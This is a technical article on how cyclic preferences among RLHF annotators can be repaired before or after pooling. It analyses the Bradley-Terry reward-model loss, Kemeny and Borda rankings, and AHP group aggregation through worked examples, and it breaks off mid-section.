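# Repairing Annotators' Cyclic Preferences Before or After Pooling Them into a Reward Model

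## Cyclic comparisons, pooling and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which responses are better. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that developers rely on it because people recognise a good response more easily than they can write down what makes a response good. The annotators who give these judgements often disagree, and some contradict themselves, for example by preferring response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Developers can remove these contradictions by correcting each annotator's answers before combining them, or by combining everyone's answers and then correcting the result. They can also leave the contradictions in, as the standard method does.

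### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows how the standard method works, using OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate these responses. The contractors then judged the models' responses to about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, they used that number as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the language model came to favour responses with high scores.

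Getting from "A is better than B" to a number takes an assumption about how scores produce answers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A to some prompt. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 between two scores means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only gaps count, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues used that freedom to shift their rewards until the contractors' own example responses averaged zero.

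Training looks for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. It minimises the loss

L = − Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

with one term for each comparison in the dataset. If the scores put the winner 3 points above the loser, the comparison adds about 0.05 to the loss. If they put the winner 3 points below, it adds about 3.05, and training pulls the two scores towards each other.

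Each term in this sum includes a prompt, a winner and a loser, but doesn't identify the annotator who compared them. One vote for A over B and one for B over A therefore add the same loss whether two people disagreed or one person changed her mind. The method treats annotators as interchangeable, as Halpern and colleagues put it, and treats their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Such conflicts are common; the InstructGPT annotators, for example, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

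### Individual cycles and pooled cycles

Preferences are transitive when preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. They are intransitive when they contain a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, because if A scores above B and B scores above C, then A must score above C.

The Bradley-Terry model treats each answer as a random draw, so an annotator who follows it exactly can still give cyclic answers. If three responses have equal scores, one in four sets of three pairwise answers will form a cycle on average. If neighbouring scores differ by 1, about one in eight will. A single observed cycle is therefore weak evidence against the model. The model does rule out a cycle in the probabilities, where A is more likely than not to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A.

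An individual cycle lies within one annotator's own comparisons. Suppose she prefers A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is better organised, and C to A because C is shorter. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, trace cycles to different attributes deciding different comparisons, as in this example. Whether such cycles count as errors is a separate question. An individual cycle can appear only if the same person judges at least three pairs that form a loop on the same prompt. Many datasets don't meet this condition. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that each annotator in RLHF sees only a small subset of the alternatives. If annotators judge only one pair per prompt, no individual cycle can occur.

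A pooled cycle lies in the majority preferences of all annotators together, and it needs no confused annotator at all. The classic example, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, has three people who each hold a perfectly consistent ranking:

| Annotator's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
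| Majority | A, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | C, 2 to 1 |

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, use the same three rankings to show that the Bradley-Terry assumption can fail for a group even if it holds for every member. They call the assumption wasteful of data, since in this example a developer could satisfy it only by discarding two of the three people's answers. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, similarly object that a score model forces a transitive order on collective preferences that may not have one.

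Individual and pooled cycles can each occur without the other. Condorcet's annotators have a pooled cycle but no individual ones. Conversely, if one annotator has a cycle and two others both rank A, B, C, the majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, which is not a cycle. This explains most of the difference between repairing before and after pooling, because a procedure can only repair the cycles that exist when it runs.

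### Ways to repair a cycle

In the smallest case, one annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The bluntest repair is to delete all three comparisons, which treats the whole cycle as uninformative and leaves the annotator with no input on these responses.

A milder repair changes one comparison. Flipping "C over A" to "A over C" gives the ranking A, B, C. Deleting it also breaks the cycle, but leaves the A–C pair with one vote fewer than the others. It is unclear which comparison to change, because flipping "A over B" gives B, C, A and flipping "B over C" gives C, A, B, and each of these rankings also contradicts just one of the annotator's answers. With more responses, the number of cycles each comparison takes part in sometimes helps. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which filters the judgements of AI models before training on them, relies on the argument that a mistaken comparison tends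 to take part in more cycles than a correct one. In a lone cycle of three, every comparison takes part in exactly one cycle, so counting cycles can't help identify the mistake.

Kemeny's rule, from 1959, generalises the search for the nearest ranking to any number of annotators and responses. It chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, summed over all annotators. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) gives an equivalent version that uses only majority margins, where a vote of 7 to 4 has a margin of 3. A ranking's score is the sum of the margins of the majorities it contradicts, and the lowest score wins. Suppose A beats B by 5 votes, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 1. The ranking A, B, C scores 1, while C, A, B scores 3 and B, C, A scores 5, so the rule chooses A, B, C and overturns the weak majority for C over A.

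Majority preferences form a graph in which each response is a point and each majority is an arrow from winner to loser, weighted by its margin. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle, and Kemeny's rule amounts to finding the one with the smallest total weight. For a single annotator who answered each pair once, every arrow weighs 1. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) notes that Kemeny's rule then coincides with Slater's, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. This is a disadvantage of repairing annotators one at a time, because one person's yes-or-no answers lack the margins that may identify the weakest link in a cycle of pooled votes.

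Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Peters proved that the problem is NP-hard even for three input rankings, a question that had been open for 25 years. Handling each annotator separately doesn't avoid this, because the problem is also NP-hard for a single set of unweighted comparisons that covers every pair. This is a practical obstacle when someone wants to rank hundreds of items, but much less so for the handful of responses that annotators usually see per prompt. Nine responses have 362,880 possible rankings, and a computer can try them all.

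All of these are hard repairs, which delete or flip answers until the rest fit a ranking. A soft repair fits a score model to one annotator's comparisons and replaces each answer with the probability that the model gives. For the lone cycle, the fitted scores are equal by symmetry, so each of the three answers becomes a tie, counted as half a win for each side. A soft repair needs no tie-breaking rule and keeps the annotator's vote on every pair, but it assumes that her answers reflect underlying scores and that her contradictions are a matter of degree.

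### Four procedures

Under repair first, the developer repairs each annotator's comparisons separately and then pools them. This removes every cycle within an individual annotator's comparisons, but the pooled comparisons may still contain cycles. Repair changes nothing for Condorcet's three annotators, for example, because none of them has a cycle until their comparisons are pooled.

The pool-first approach combines annotators' preferences before repairing cycles. *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with AI models as the annotators. It adds up their preferences into one weighted graph, then removes an approximately minimal feedback arc set. An annotator's own contradictions may cancel against other annotators' votes before the repair begins.

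Developers usually pool comparisons without repairing cycles first. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairwise comparisons reduced to one chosen and one rejected response, although he also warns that preferences on complex matters can be intransitive. The Bradley-Terry fit then produces a compromise between conflicting comparisons, and its scores are always transitive, even when the comparisons are cyclic. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. This discards the margin of each vote but doesn't repair the cycles, since the majorities can still be cyclic, as Condorcet's are.

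Joint estimation leaves the comparisons alone and gives each annotator a reliability, which it estimates together with the scores. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, write the chance that annotator s prefers A to B as

P(A beats B) = σ(β_s (r(A) − r(B))),

with β_s between −1 and 1. At β_s = 1 the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, at 0 she answers at random, and at −1 she systematically picks the worse response. An older model, Crowd-BT, has each annotator answer from the true scores with some probability and from the reversed scores otherwise. In both, the shared scores lean most on the annotators whose answers fit them.

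Reliability in this sense measures agreement with the group, not consistency. An annotator whose ranking is perfectly consistent but the reverse of everyone else's would get a negative β_s, while one who sometimes cycles but mostly sides with the group would do fairly well. Comparing reward gaps across procedures is also difficult because the data cannot fix their size. Doubling all the scores and halving all the reliabilities leaves every probability unchanged. Shejole and colleagues therefore adopt a convention of scaling the rewards to a standard spread.

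### Ranking as a repair at the point of collection

The InstructGPT data had no individual cycles of the kind described here, because each annotator's comparisons for a prompt came from a single ranking, which cannot produce a cycle. To speed up collection, the researchers showed an annotator between four and nine responses to a prompt and had her rank them. They then turned each ranking into all the pairwise comparisons it implies, 6 for four responses and 36 for nine.

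Collecting rankings is a form of repairing first, because the annotator resolves any contradictions herself before pooling. Nobody records the answers she would have given pair by pair. If she would have chosen C over A in isolation, but put A at the top of her list and C at the bottom, the dataset contains only "A over C". A developer who later wanted to pool first and repair afterwards would not have the original contradictions to work with. Pooling can still produce cycles, as in Condorcet's paradox, where each person submits a ranking.

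Ouyang and colleagues also divided the loss for each ranking by its number of pairs, so a single comparison from a list of four weighs six times as much as one from a list of nine. Such weighting choices can affect the fitted rewards as well as the repair itself.

### What changing the order could change

The comparison varies only whether repair comes before or after pooling. The data, the repair method, its tie-breaking rule and the way of fitting the reward model stay the same. The two orders can produce different rankings of the responses or different gaps between their rewards.

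An election depends mostly on the ranking, but RLHF also depends on the gaps between scores, because the scores are real-valued and reinforcement learning acts on their size. In the idealised optimum that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the odds of one response against another by e raised to the product of their reward gap and a strength setting. With that setting at 1, a gap of 1.1 roughly triples the odds and a gap of 0 leaves them unchanged.

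The earlier group has three annotators, one with the cycle and two who rank A, B, C. The table shows the group's pooled votes after each treatment of the answers from the annotator with the cycle.

| First annotator's answers | A against B | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 3–0 | 3–0 | 2–1 |
| All three deleted | 2–0 | 2–0 | 2–0 |
| "C over A" flipped | 3–0 | 3–0 | 3–0 |
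| "A over B" flipped | 2–1 | 3–0 | 2–1 |
| "B over C" flipped | 3–0 | 2–1 | 2–1 |
| Smoothed into ties | 2.5–0.5 | 2.5–0.5 | 2.5–0.5 |

Pooling first gives the top row, because the majorities contain no cycle to repair. A Bradley-Terry fit then puts A about 1.1 above B and B about 1.1 above C. Repairing first gives one of the other rows. If the repair flips "A over B", A and B each win four comparisons in total, so the fit gives them the same reward even though A still beats B by two votes to one. If it flips "C over A" or deletes the cycle, all the remaining votes agree, and the fitted gaps grow without limit unless something else in training limits them. Smoothing changes every count in the table but gives the same rewards as leaving the answers alone.

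One in three annotators contradicts herself here, which is a high proportion, and the result would change far less in a large pool with few cycles. Each of Condorcet's annotators is consistent, so repairing before pooling changes nothing, and the fitted model gives A, B and C equal rewards. Repairing after pooling requires reversing one of three equally strong majorities, so the tie-breaking rule decides which response ranks highest.

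## What the Bradley-Terry equations say about the order

In the three-annotator example above, replacing one annotator's cycle with ties changed every vote count but not the rewards. The algebra of the Bradley-Terry loss shows why, and also shows for which repairs it matters whether they are made before or after pooling.

### A cycle counts as three ties

Take one prompt and write r_i for the score of response i. If i beats j, the comparison adds −log σ(r_i − r_j) to the loss, which equals log(e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) − r_i. The logarithm is the same whichever response wins. The answer affects only the last term, which subtracts the winner's score. Adding up all the comparisons for the prompt gives

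L = Σ n_ij log(e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) − Σ W_i r_i.

The first sum is over pairs of responses, where n_ij is the number of times annotators compared i with j. The second is over single responses, where W_i is the number of times response i won. The loss depends on the annotators' answers only through these two counts.

Suppose an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Her choices add one comparison to each pair and one win to each response. The opposite cycle or three ties would add the same amounts, since with ties each response gets half a win from each of its two comparisons. The Bradley-Terry loss is therefore the same in all three cases, whatever the scores. The same is true of longer cycles, because each response in them wins once and loses once.

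The win totals are a sufficient statistic, which means that the individual results add no further information about the scores. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) presents a 1963 argument by Bühlmann and Huber for the converse. Suppose that win totals are sufficient in some model where the chance of each result depends only on the strengths of the two items. Reversing a cycle doesn't change the totals, so it can't change the likelihood either. The log-odds around every loop must therefore add up to zero, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. This exact cancellation is therefore specific to Bradley-Terry. The Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses a normal curve in place of the logistic one, lacks it, although Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar.

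Cycles are also the only part of an annotator's judgments that doesn't affect the fit, at least if the annotator judges every pair once. *Rock, Paper, Scissors, Etc* (2018) proves that reversing three-way cycles, one after another, can turn any complete set of results into any other with the same win totals.

A neural reward model computes r_i from the text of the prompt and response, so its scores can't all vary independently, but the formula for the loss still applies. Two datasets with the same win totals and pair counts have the same loss for every setting of the network's weights. If training starts from the same weights and uses the whole dataset at every step, it follows the same path on both. In practice, training uses small batches, and the three comparisons of a cycle may fall into different ones, so the paths can differ slightly, although the average gradient at any given weights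 is the same. All this still holds with a penalty on large scores or weights, because the penalty doesn't depend on the annotators' answers.

The three comparisons cancel only if they carry equal weight and involve the same responses to the same prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a pipeline for cleaning preference data, reports that cycles typically appear as clusters of inconsistent labels "over similar prompts and responses". The pipeline looks for these clusters so that they don't dominate training. Wins and losses on similar texts cancel only as far as the network gives those texts similar scores. Within a single prompt, though, a complete cycle can't favour any response and only pulls the scores together, as ties do.

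### Soft repair makes the order irrelevant

At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. This gives one equation per response:

W_i = Σ n_ij σ(r_i − r_j),

where the sum runs over the other responses j. The right-hand side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict for response i. As Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, put it, the observed and expected numbers of wins must be equal for each competitor. The conclusions below about repair and pooling are deductions from these equations; they don't come from an experiment or a published theorem about repair.

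A soft repair replaces an annotator's answers with fitted probabilities. By the equation above, these probabilities add up to the same win totals as the answers, and the number of comparisons per pair doesn't change. Pooling adds up the win totals and pair counts of all the annotators, so the pooled figures are the same with or without the repair. Repairing after pooling, which replaces the pooled votes with probabilities fitted to them, also preserves these figures. Repairing first, pooling first and not repairing at all therefore give the same reward model.

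If an annotator's answers form a perfect ranking, fitting Bradley-Terry to them alone gives no finite scores, because the fit keeps improving as the gaps between scores grow. The fitted probabilities still approach 0 and 1, matching her answers. More generally, *To stay discovered* (2018) shows that Bradley-Terry probabilities can produce essentially every possible set of expected win totals in a contest where each pair meets once, though the most extreme sets appear only as limits.

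The result fails if the developer adds a penalty to each annotator's own fit. A common choice adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, where λ sets the strength. W_i minus the expected wins then equals λ r_i, so high-scoring responses lose some wins and low-scoring ones gain some. With λ = 1, an annotator who ranks A, B, C contributes about 1.4 wins for A instead of 2, and about 0.6 for C instead of 0. An annotator with a lone cycle has equal scores and still contributes one win for each response. The penalty thus weakens the consistent annotator's votes and leaves the cyclic annotator's contribution unchanged, even though the repair is meant to address the cycle.

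### Flipping and deleting change the data

Flipping "C over A" to "A over C" takes a win from C and gives it to A. If an annotator judged every pair, repairing her cyclic answers with such flips always changes the win totals. Her repaired answers rank all m responses, so their win totals are m − 1, m − 2 and so on down to 0. Cyclic answers can't have those totals, because the response with m − 1 wins must beat all the others, the response with m − 2 wins must beat all but that one, and so on down the list, which makes the answers a ranking with no cycle.

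How much this matters for the pooled reward depends on how the repair breaks ties. A lone cycle has three equally good repairs. Across them, each response gets two wins once, one win once and none once, so it averages one win, the same as before the repair. Choosing among the repairs at random therefore adds some noise to the pooled totals but leaves them unchanged on average. If 100 annotators hold the same cycle, random repair would typically move a response's total by about 8 wins, out of the 200 comparisons in which they judged it. A fixed rule, such as always reversing the comparison that came last, could instead shift the totals in the same direction for all 100 annotators.

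Deleting a whole cycle removes one win and two comparisons from each response in it. A cycle of three responses affects the scores as three ties would, so deleting it generally widens the gaps between them. If there are only three responses and each pair was compared equally often, the ranking can't change, because every response loses one win and the pair counts stay equal.

With more responses, deletion can leave some pairs with fewer comparisons than others, and then the ranking may change. Suppose three annotators judge A, B, C and D. The first prefers A to the rest, but also prefers B to C, C to D and D to B. The second ranks them B, C, D, A, and the third ranks them A, B, D, C. A and B win six comparisons each, and C and D win three each, so the fit scores A and B equally, 1.10 above C and D. Deleting the first annotator's cycle leaves A with six wins from nine comparisons and B with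 five from seven. The fit now scores B at 1.55 and A at 1.28, with C and D at 0. B's score rises because the deleted comparisons had the same effect on the fit as ties between B and two weaker responses. If ten such groups were pooled with one more annotator who ranks A, B, C, D, A would score slightly higher than B before the deletion, and B would score higher than A after it.

### An example with five annotators

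Suppose five annotators judge every pair of A, B and C. Two have cyclic preferences: A over B, B over C and C over A. Two others rank them A, B, C, and one ranks them B, A, C. The table shows how the pooled data change if the developer treats both cyclic annotators the same way. Rewards are measured relative to C.

| Treatment of the two cycles | A–B | B–C | A–C | Wins for A, B, C | Rewards for A, B, C |
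|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 4–1 | 5–0 | 3–2 | 7, 6, 2 | 1.55, 1.24, 0 |
| Smoothed into ties | 3–2 | 4–1 | 4–1 | 7, 6, 2 | 1.55, 1.24, 0 |
| "A over B" reversed | 2–3 | 5–0 | 3–2 | 5, 8, 2 | 0.97, 1.94, 0 |
| "B over C" reversed | 4–1 | 3–2 | 3–2 | 7, 4, 4 | 0.85, 0, 0 |
| "C over A" reversed | 4–1 | 5–0 | 5–0 | 9, 6, 0 | no finite fit |
| Deleted | 2–1 | 3–0 | 3–0 | 5, 4, 0 | no finite fit |

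The top row shows the result of pooling first. The majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so there is no pooled cycle to repair. The fitted scores give A a 58% chance of beating B and an 82% chance of beating C. Over five comparisons with each, A's predicted wins are 2.9 against B and 4.1 against C. A actually won 4 and 3, but both totals are 7 because the equations require A's predicted and actual total wins to match.

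Repairing before pooling gives a different result for each preference we might reverse. Reversing "A over B" makes B the highest-rated response, even though four of the five annotators had preferred A to B. Reversing "B over C" keeps A the highest-rated and leaves B and C tied. Reversing "C over A" leaves C with no wins.

The reward after reversing "A over B" also fits the original comparisons worse, as any change from the originally fitted scores must. Its loss on the 15 original answers is about 9.7, compared with 8.4 for the unrepaired fit and 10.4 for scoring all three responses equally. Since the repair can't improve the fit to what annotators said, anyone defending it has to argue that the flipped answers were mistakes.

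The fitted rewards can't be used to tell whether a vote table came from confused annotators or consistent ones. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* by Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), two people rank the options red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. Nobody's preferences are cyclic, but the win totals are again 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, with five votes per pair. The fitted rewards are therefore the same as in the top row of the table, but the majorities differ. Blue beats both red and green by 3 to 2, whereas A, the response with seven wins, beats both others in the table. Reversing the two cycles in the table produces the vote counts for red, blue and green.

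The cancellation disappears if the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting. Halpern and colleagues explain that this amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majorities they win. With majority labels, A would rank first in the table and blue in the other group, even though both groups have the same original win totals. Even soft repair could then change the outcome. If the two cyclic annotators held the opposite cycle, B would beat A by 3 to 2, but smoothing their answers into ties would make A beat B by 3 to 2.

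Pooling first also changes the reward if the pooled votes contain a cycle. Condorcet's three annotators give each response three wins, so the rewards are equal. Moving one vote from C to A breaks the cycle, making the win totals 4, 3 and 2 and the gaps between neighbouring rewards about 0.47. Deleting every comparison between A and C also breaks the cycle, but the gaps are then 0.69. Both repairs rank the responses A, B, C, but reinforcement learning would push harder towards A after the deletion.

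### When the scores are finite

If a response never wins, lowering its score always reduces the loss, so no finite score is best. More generally, as Ford published in 1957, finite scores exist only if the responses cannot be divided into two groups where one group won every comparison between them. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) states this condition using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. Once the developer fixes an overall level for the scores, the fit is finite and unique exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every response to every other.

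The same paper shows that cycles can affect the calculation without changing its answer. Zermelo's algorithm from the 1920s updates the scores using only win totals and pair counts, and it always converges if a finite fit exists. A newer family of algorithms uses the individual pair results along the way to reach the same solution faster. Han and colleagues found that some of these algorithms may fail to converge if they update all the scores at once and the results depart far from the Bradley-Terry model.

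*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that the condition for a finite fit can fail even if the comparisons connect all the items, and that it is informative only after all the results are in. A developer therefore can't tell from a dataset's design whether its repaired version will have finite scores. In the five-annotator example, reversing "B over C" gives a finite fit, but reversing "C over A" doesn't.

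Data without cycles never has a finite fit. A cycle here can be as short as one annotator preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. Without cycles, at least one response never loses. If every response had lost, one could trace back from each response to one that beat it until some response came up twice, which would be a cycle. The fit raises the unbeaten response's score without limit. Butler and Whelan call this case complete separation, in which the fitted probability of every observed result is 1.

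Bradley-Terry scores therefore stay finite only if some comparisons disagree. Repairing each annotator's cycles before pooling usually leaves plenty of disagreement, because annotators still contradict each other. Repairing the data after pooling may leave none, especially if the developer keeps only the majority preference on each pair. There is also no disagreement on any prompt with a single comparison in the dataset.

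Even without a finite fit, some gaps may have definite values. Butler and Whelan put two items in the same group when a chain of wins runs from each to the other. Gaps within a group are finite, and comparisons between groups drop out of the calculation when their fitted probability is 1. After "C over A" is reversed, A and B form one group and C stands alone. The gap between A and B then depends only on their 4–1 vote, so it is log 4, or 1.39. Before the repair it was 0.31, because A's weaker record against C lowered A's score.

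Regularisation, meaning anything in training that discourages extreme scores, then determines how far C falls. Under the earlier penalty on squared scores, A scores about 4.4 above C when λ = 0.1 and about 2.3 above when λ = 1. If reinforcement learning uses a strength of 1, the first gap multiplies the odds of A against C by about 84 and the second by about 10. Stopping training early and making a network use the same weights for many prompts also limit the gaps. In these cases, the size of the reward gap depends on the developer's settings as well as the annotators' preferences.

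### Why the rewards follow Borda scores

When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the equality between observed and expected wins also means that the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score, which is a response's average share of wins against the others. A response with a higher reward is more likely to beat any given opponent, so its expected win total is higher. Since expected totals equal observed totals, it also has more observed wins and therefore a higher Borda score.

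*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves for RLHF that a model that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss ranks alternatives by Borda score, whatever hidden context produced the answers. "Hidden context" is the paper's term for anything that affects an annotator's answers but isn't part of the reward model's input, including who the annotator is and whatever makes a person's judgements vary from one moment to the next.

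The theorem rests on idealised conditions. Data are unlimited, every pair is equally likely to be compared, and the reward model can give each alternative any score. The proof also adds a penalty on squared scores, because the plain loss may have no minimum. This doesn't change the ranking, since the penalty term also rises with the score. Halpern and colleagues give a version that omits the penalty and assumes that a finite minimum exists. It allows some responses to come up more often than others, provided that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution.

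Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theorem on artificial data. Their alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Each number below 0.8 had a utility equal to the number itself, and each number from 0.8 upwards had a utility of either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. The average utility of every alternative therefore equalled its number, but the learned rewards followed the Borda scores rather than these averages. This supports the theorem in a setting where the reward model can fit each alternative closely.

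Real datasets rarely satisfy the conditions, and unequal pair counts alone can make the Bradley-Terry order differ from the order by win rate. Suppose B beats A in two of three comparisons, A beats C in nine of ten, and nobody compares B with C. A has won 77% of its comparisons and B only 67%, but the Bradley-Terry fit scores B 0.69 higher than A because most of A's wins came against a weak opponent. A repair that deletes comparisons can create this kind of imbalance, as in the example with four responses. The dependence on win totals and pair counts is more general than the Borda theorem, because it holds for any set of comparisons and any reward model that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss.

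Borda scores also show why a balanced pooled cycle causes trouble later in training. Every response in such a cycle has the same score, so the preferences give no reason to favour any of them. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that randomness in training would probably still leave one response with a slightly higher reward, and reinforcement learning would then favour it. Repairing the cycle before fitting has a similar result, except that the tie-breaking rule determines which response is favoured.

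### The cost of pooled cycles

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) measures how poorly a reward model's scores fit pooled preferences that contain cycles. Its measure, the excess loss, is the reward model's loss minus the lowest loss that any model could achieve if it knew the exact share of annotators who prefer each option in every pair.

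The excess loss is provably the sum of two parts, the embedding loss and the agreement cost. The embedding loss arises because a reward model first turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and may give different responses the same one. The model must then give those responses the same score, even if annotators clearly prefer one of them. The agreement cost arises because the preferences left after this merging may not fit any single set of scores. A richer embedding reduces the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost, because it separates responses whose preferences form cycles.

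The size of the agreement cost depends on what Dong and colleagues call the cycle sum. For three responses, this is the log-odds that A beats B, plus the log-odds that B beats C, plus the log-odds that C beats A. If scores could match the preferences, each log-odds would be a gap between two scores, and the three gaps would cancel. The paper proves that

agreement cost ≥ 1/18 × the average of κC²,

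where C is the cycle sum of three randomly drawn responses. The weight κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among their three pairs, where p is the share of preferences for one side. The bound applies to reward models whose predictions are no more lopsided than the pooled preferences themselves.

The paper's example has three responses in a cycle, each beating the next with probability 2/3. The cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. The best-fitting scores are equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. The formulas give an agreement cost of about 0.038 per draw, counting draws that pair a response with itself. The lower bound is 0.012, and an upper bound from the paper's appendix is 0.040. The lower bound proves that some agreement cost is unavoidable, but it is only about a third of the actual value here.

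A cycle sum can be large even if the majorities are transitive. If 80% prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, the sum is about 2.37, which is larger than the sum in the example with a true cycle. Scores that matched the first two percentages would predict that 94% prefer A to C, not 60%. Repairing only majority cycles would leave this mismatch in place.

The agreement cost is nevertheless a poor guide to whether a repair has changed the reward. In the five-annotator example, the loss at the best scores exceeds the minimum possible loss by about 2.5 in total over the 15 comparisons. Smoothing the two cycles into ties reduces this excess to about 0.03, because scores can almost reproduce the smoothed votes. Smoothing raises the minimum possible loss but leaves the fitted rewards exactly the same.

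Dong and colleagues assume that each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model with her own scores, so no annotator's underlying probabilities contain a cycle. The agreement cost in their theory therefore comes entirely from combining the preferences of annotators who disagree. Replacing each annotator's answers with her true probabilities would not change that cost.

Their experiments used artificial preferences and three real datasets: ratings of jokes from Jester, rankings of sushi types, and human judgements of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. They varied the size of the embedding and fitted one score to each group of items that shared an embedding. As the embedding grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, although for MT-Bench they say only that it "may be". The joke and sushi data are especially informative about pooling,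 because pairwise preferences from one person's ratings or ranking can't contain a cycle. Repairing each person's preferences before pooling would have changed nothing in those two datasets, yet the agreement cost remained. The experiments included no repairs, so they don't directly compare the two orders.

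## Least-squares scoring and group decision analysis

Decision analysts compared the two orders decades before anyone trained a reward model, in a setting where people say how much better one item is than another. In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977, an expert gives each pairwise comparison as a ratio, usually between 1/9 and 9. A ratio of 4 for A over B means A is four times as good as B. The ratios form a matrix, where a_ij is the ratio for item i over item j and a_ji = 1/a_ij. The analyst derives a priority for each item from this matrix. Priorities are positive numbers, and only the ratios between them matter, so their logarithms behave like rewards.

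A matrix is consistent if a_ik = a_ij × a_jk for every three items i, j and k. For example, if A is twice as good as B and B is twice as good as C, then A must be four times as good as C. This is stricter than having no cycle, because an expert who called A three times as good as C would be inconsistent even though her preferences contain no cycle.

### Averaging judgments or averaging priorities

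*Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for a group to combine its matrices. The group can pool first, by averaging the experts' ratios for each pair and deriving priorities from the averaged matrix. Or it can derive each expert's priorities and average those, which is a form of repairing first because priorities w_i imply a perfectly consistent matrix with entries w_i/w_j.

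Analysts average ratios with the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers, because the arithmetic mean can give contradictory results. If one expert says that A is four times as good as B and another says that B is four times as good as A, the arithmetic mean makes each option 2.125 times as good as the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

The simplest way to derive priorities is also a geometric mean. For n items, it sets

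w_i = (a_i1 × a_i2 × … × a_in)^(1/n),

and then rescales the results. Analysts also call this the logarithmic least-squares method, because it minimises the sum of squared differences between log a_ij and log(w_i/w_j).

In the example below, the first expert's preferences form a cycle. She considers A eight times as good as B, B four times as good as C, and C twice as good as A. The second expert is consistent.

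| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Priorities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 8 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 : 1 : 1 |
| Second expert | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 : 4 : 1 |
| Averaged judgments | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 : 2 : 1 |

For the first expert, the products of the ratios are 4 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/2 for C, and their cube roots are in the proportion 2 : 1 : 1. The averaged judgments give 4 : 2 : 1. Averaging the two experts' priorities gives √(2×8), √(1×4) and √(1×1), which is also 4 : 2 : 1.

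The two orders agree because both steps average logarithms, and the order of averaging doesn't change the result. An item's log-priority is the average of its log-ratios across opponents, and the group's log-ratio is an average across experts. Aguarón, Escobar and Moreno-Jiménez (2023), in *Reducing incompatibility in a local AHP-group decision making context*, state the general result, which allows experts to have different weights, and credit it to work from 1994 and 2004.

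The result depends on using the geometric mean at both steps. If the group scaled each expert's priorities to sum to 1 and took the arithmetic mean, A would come out 3.4 times as good as C instead of 4 times. *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM* (2023) argues against averaging priorities directly, because only their ratios carry information. Averaging the logarithms of those ratios is equivalent to taking their geometric mean.

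### The eigenvector method

Saaty's own method for deriving priorities remains the most popular, according to Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*. It looks for positive priorities that satisfy

a_i1 w_1 + a_i2 w_2 + … + a_in w_n = λ w_i

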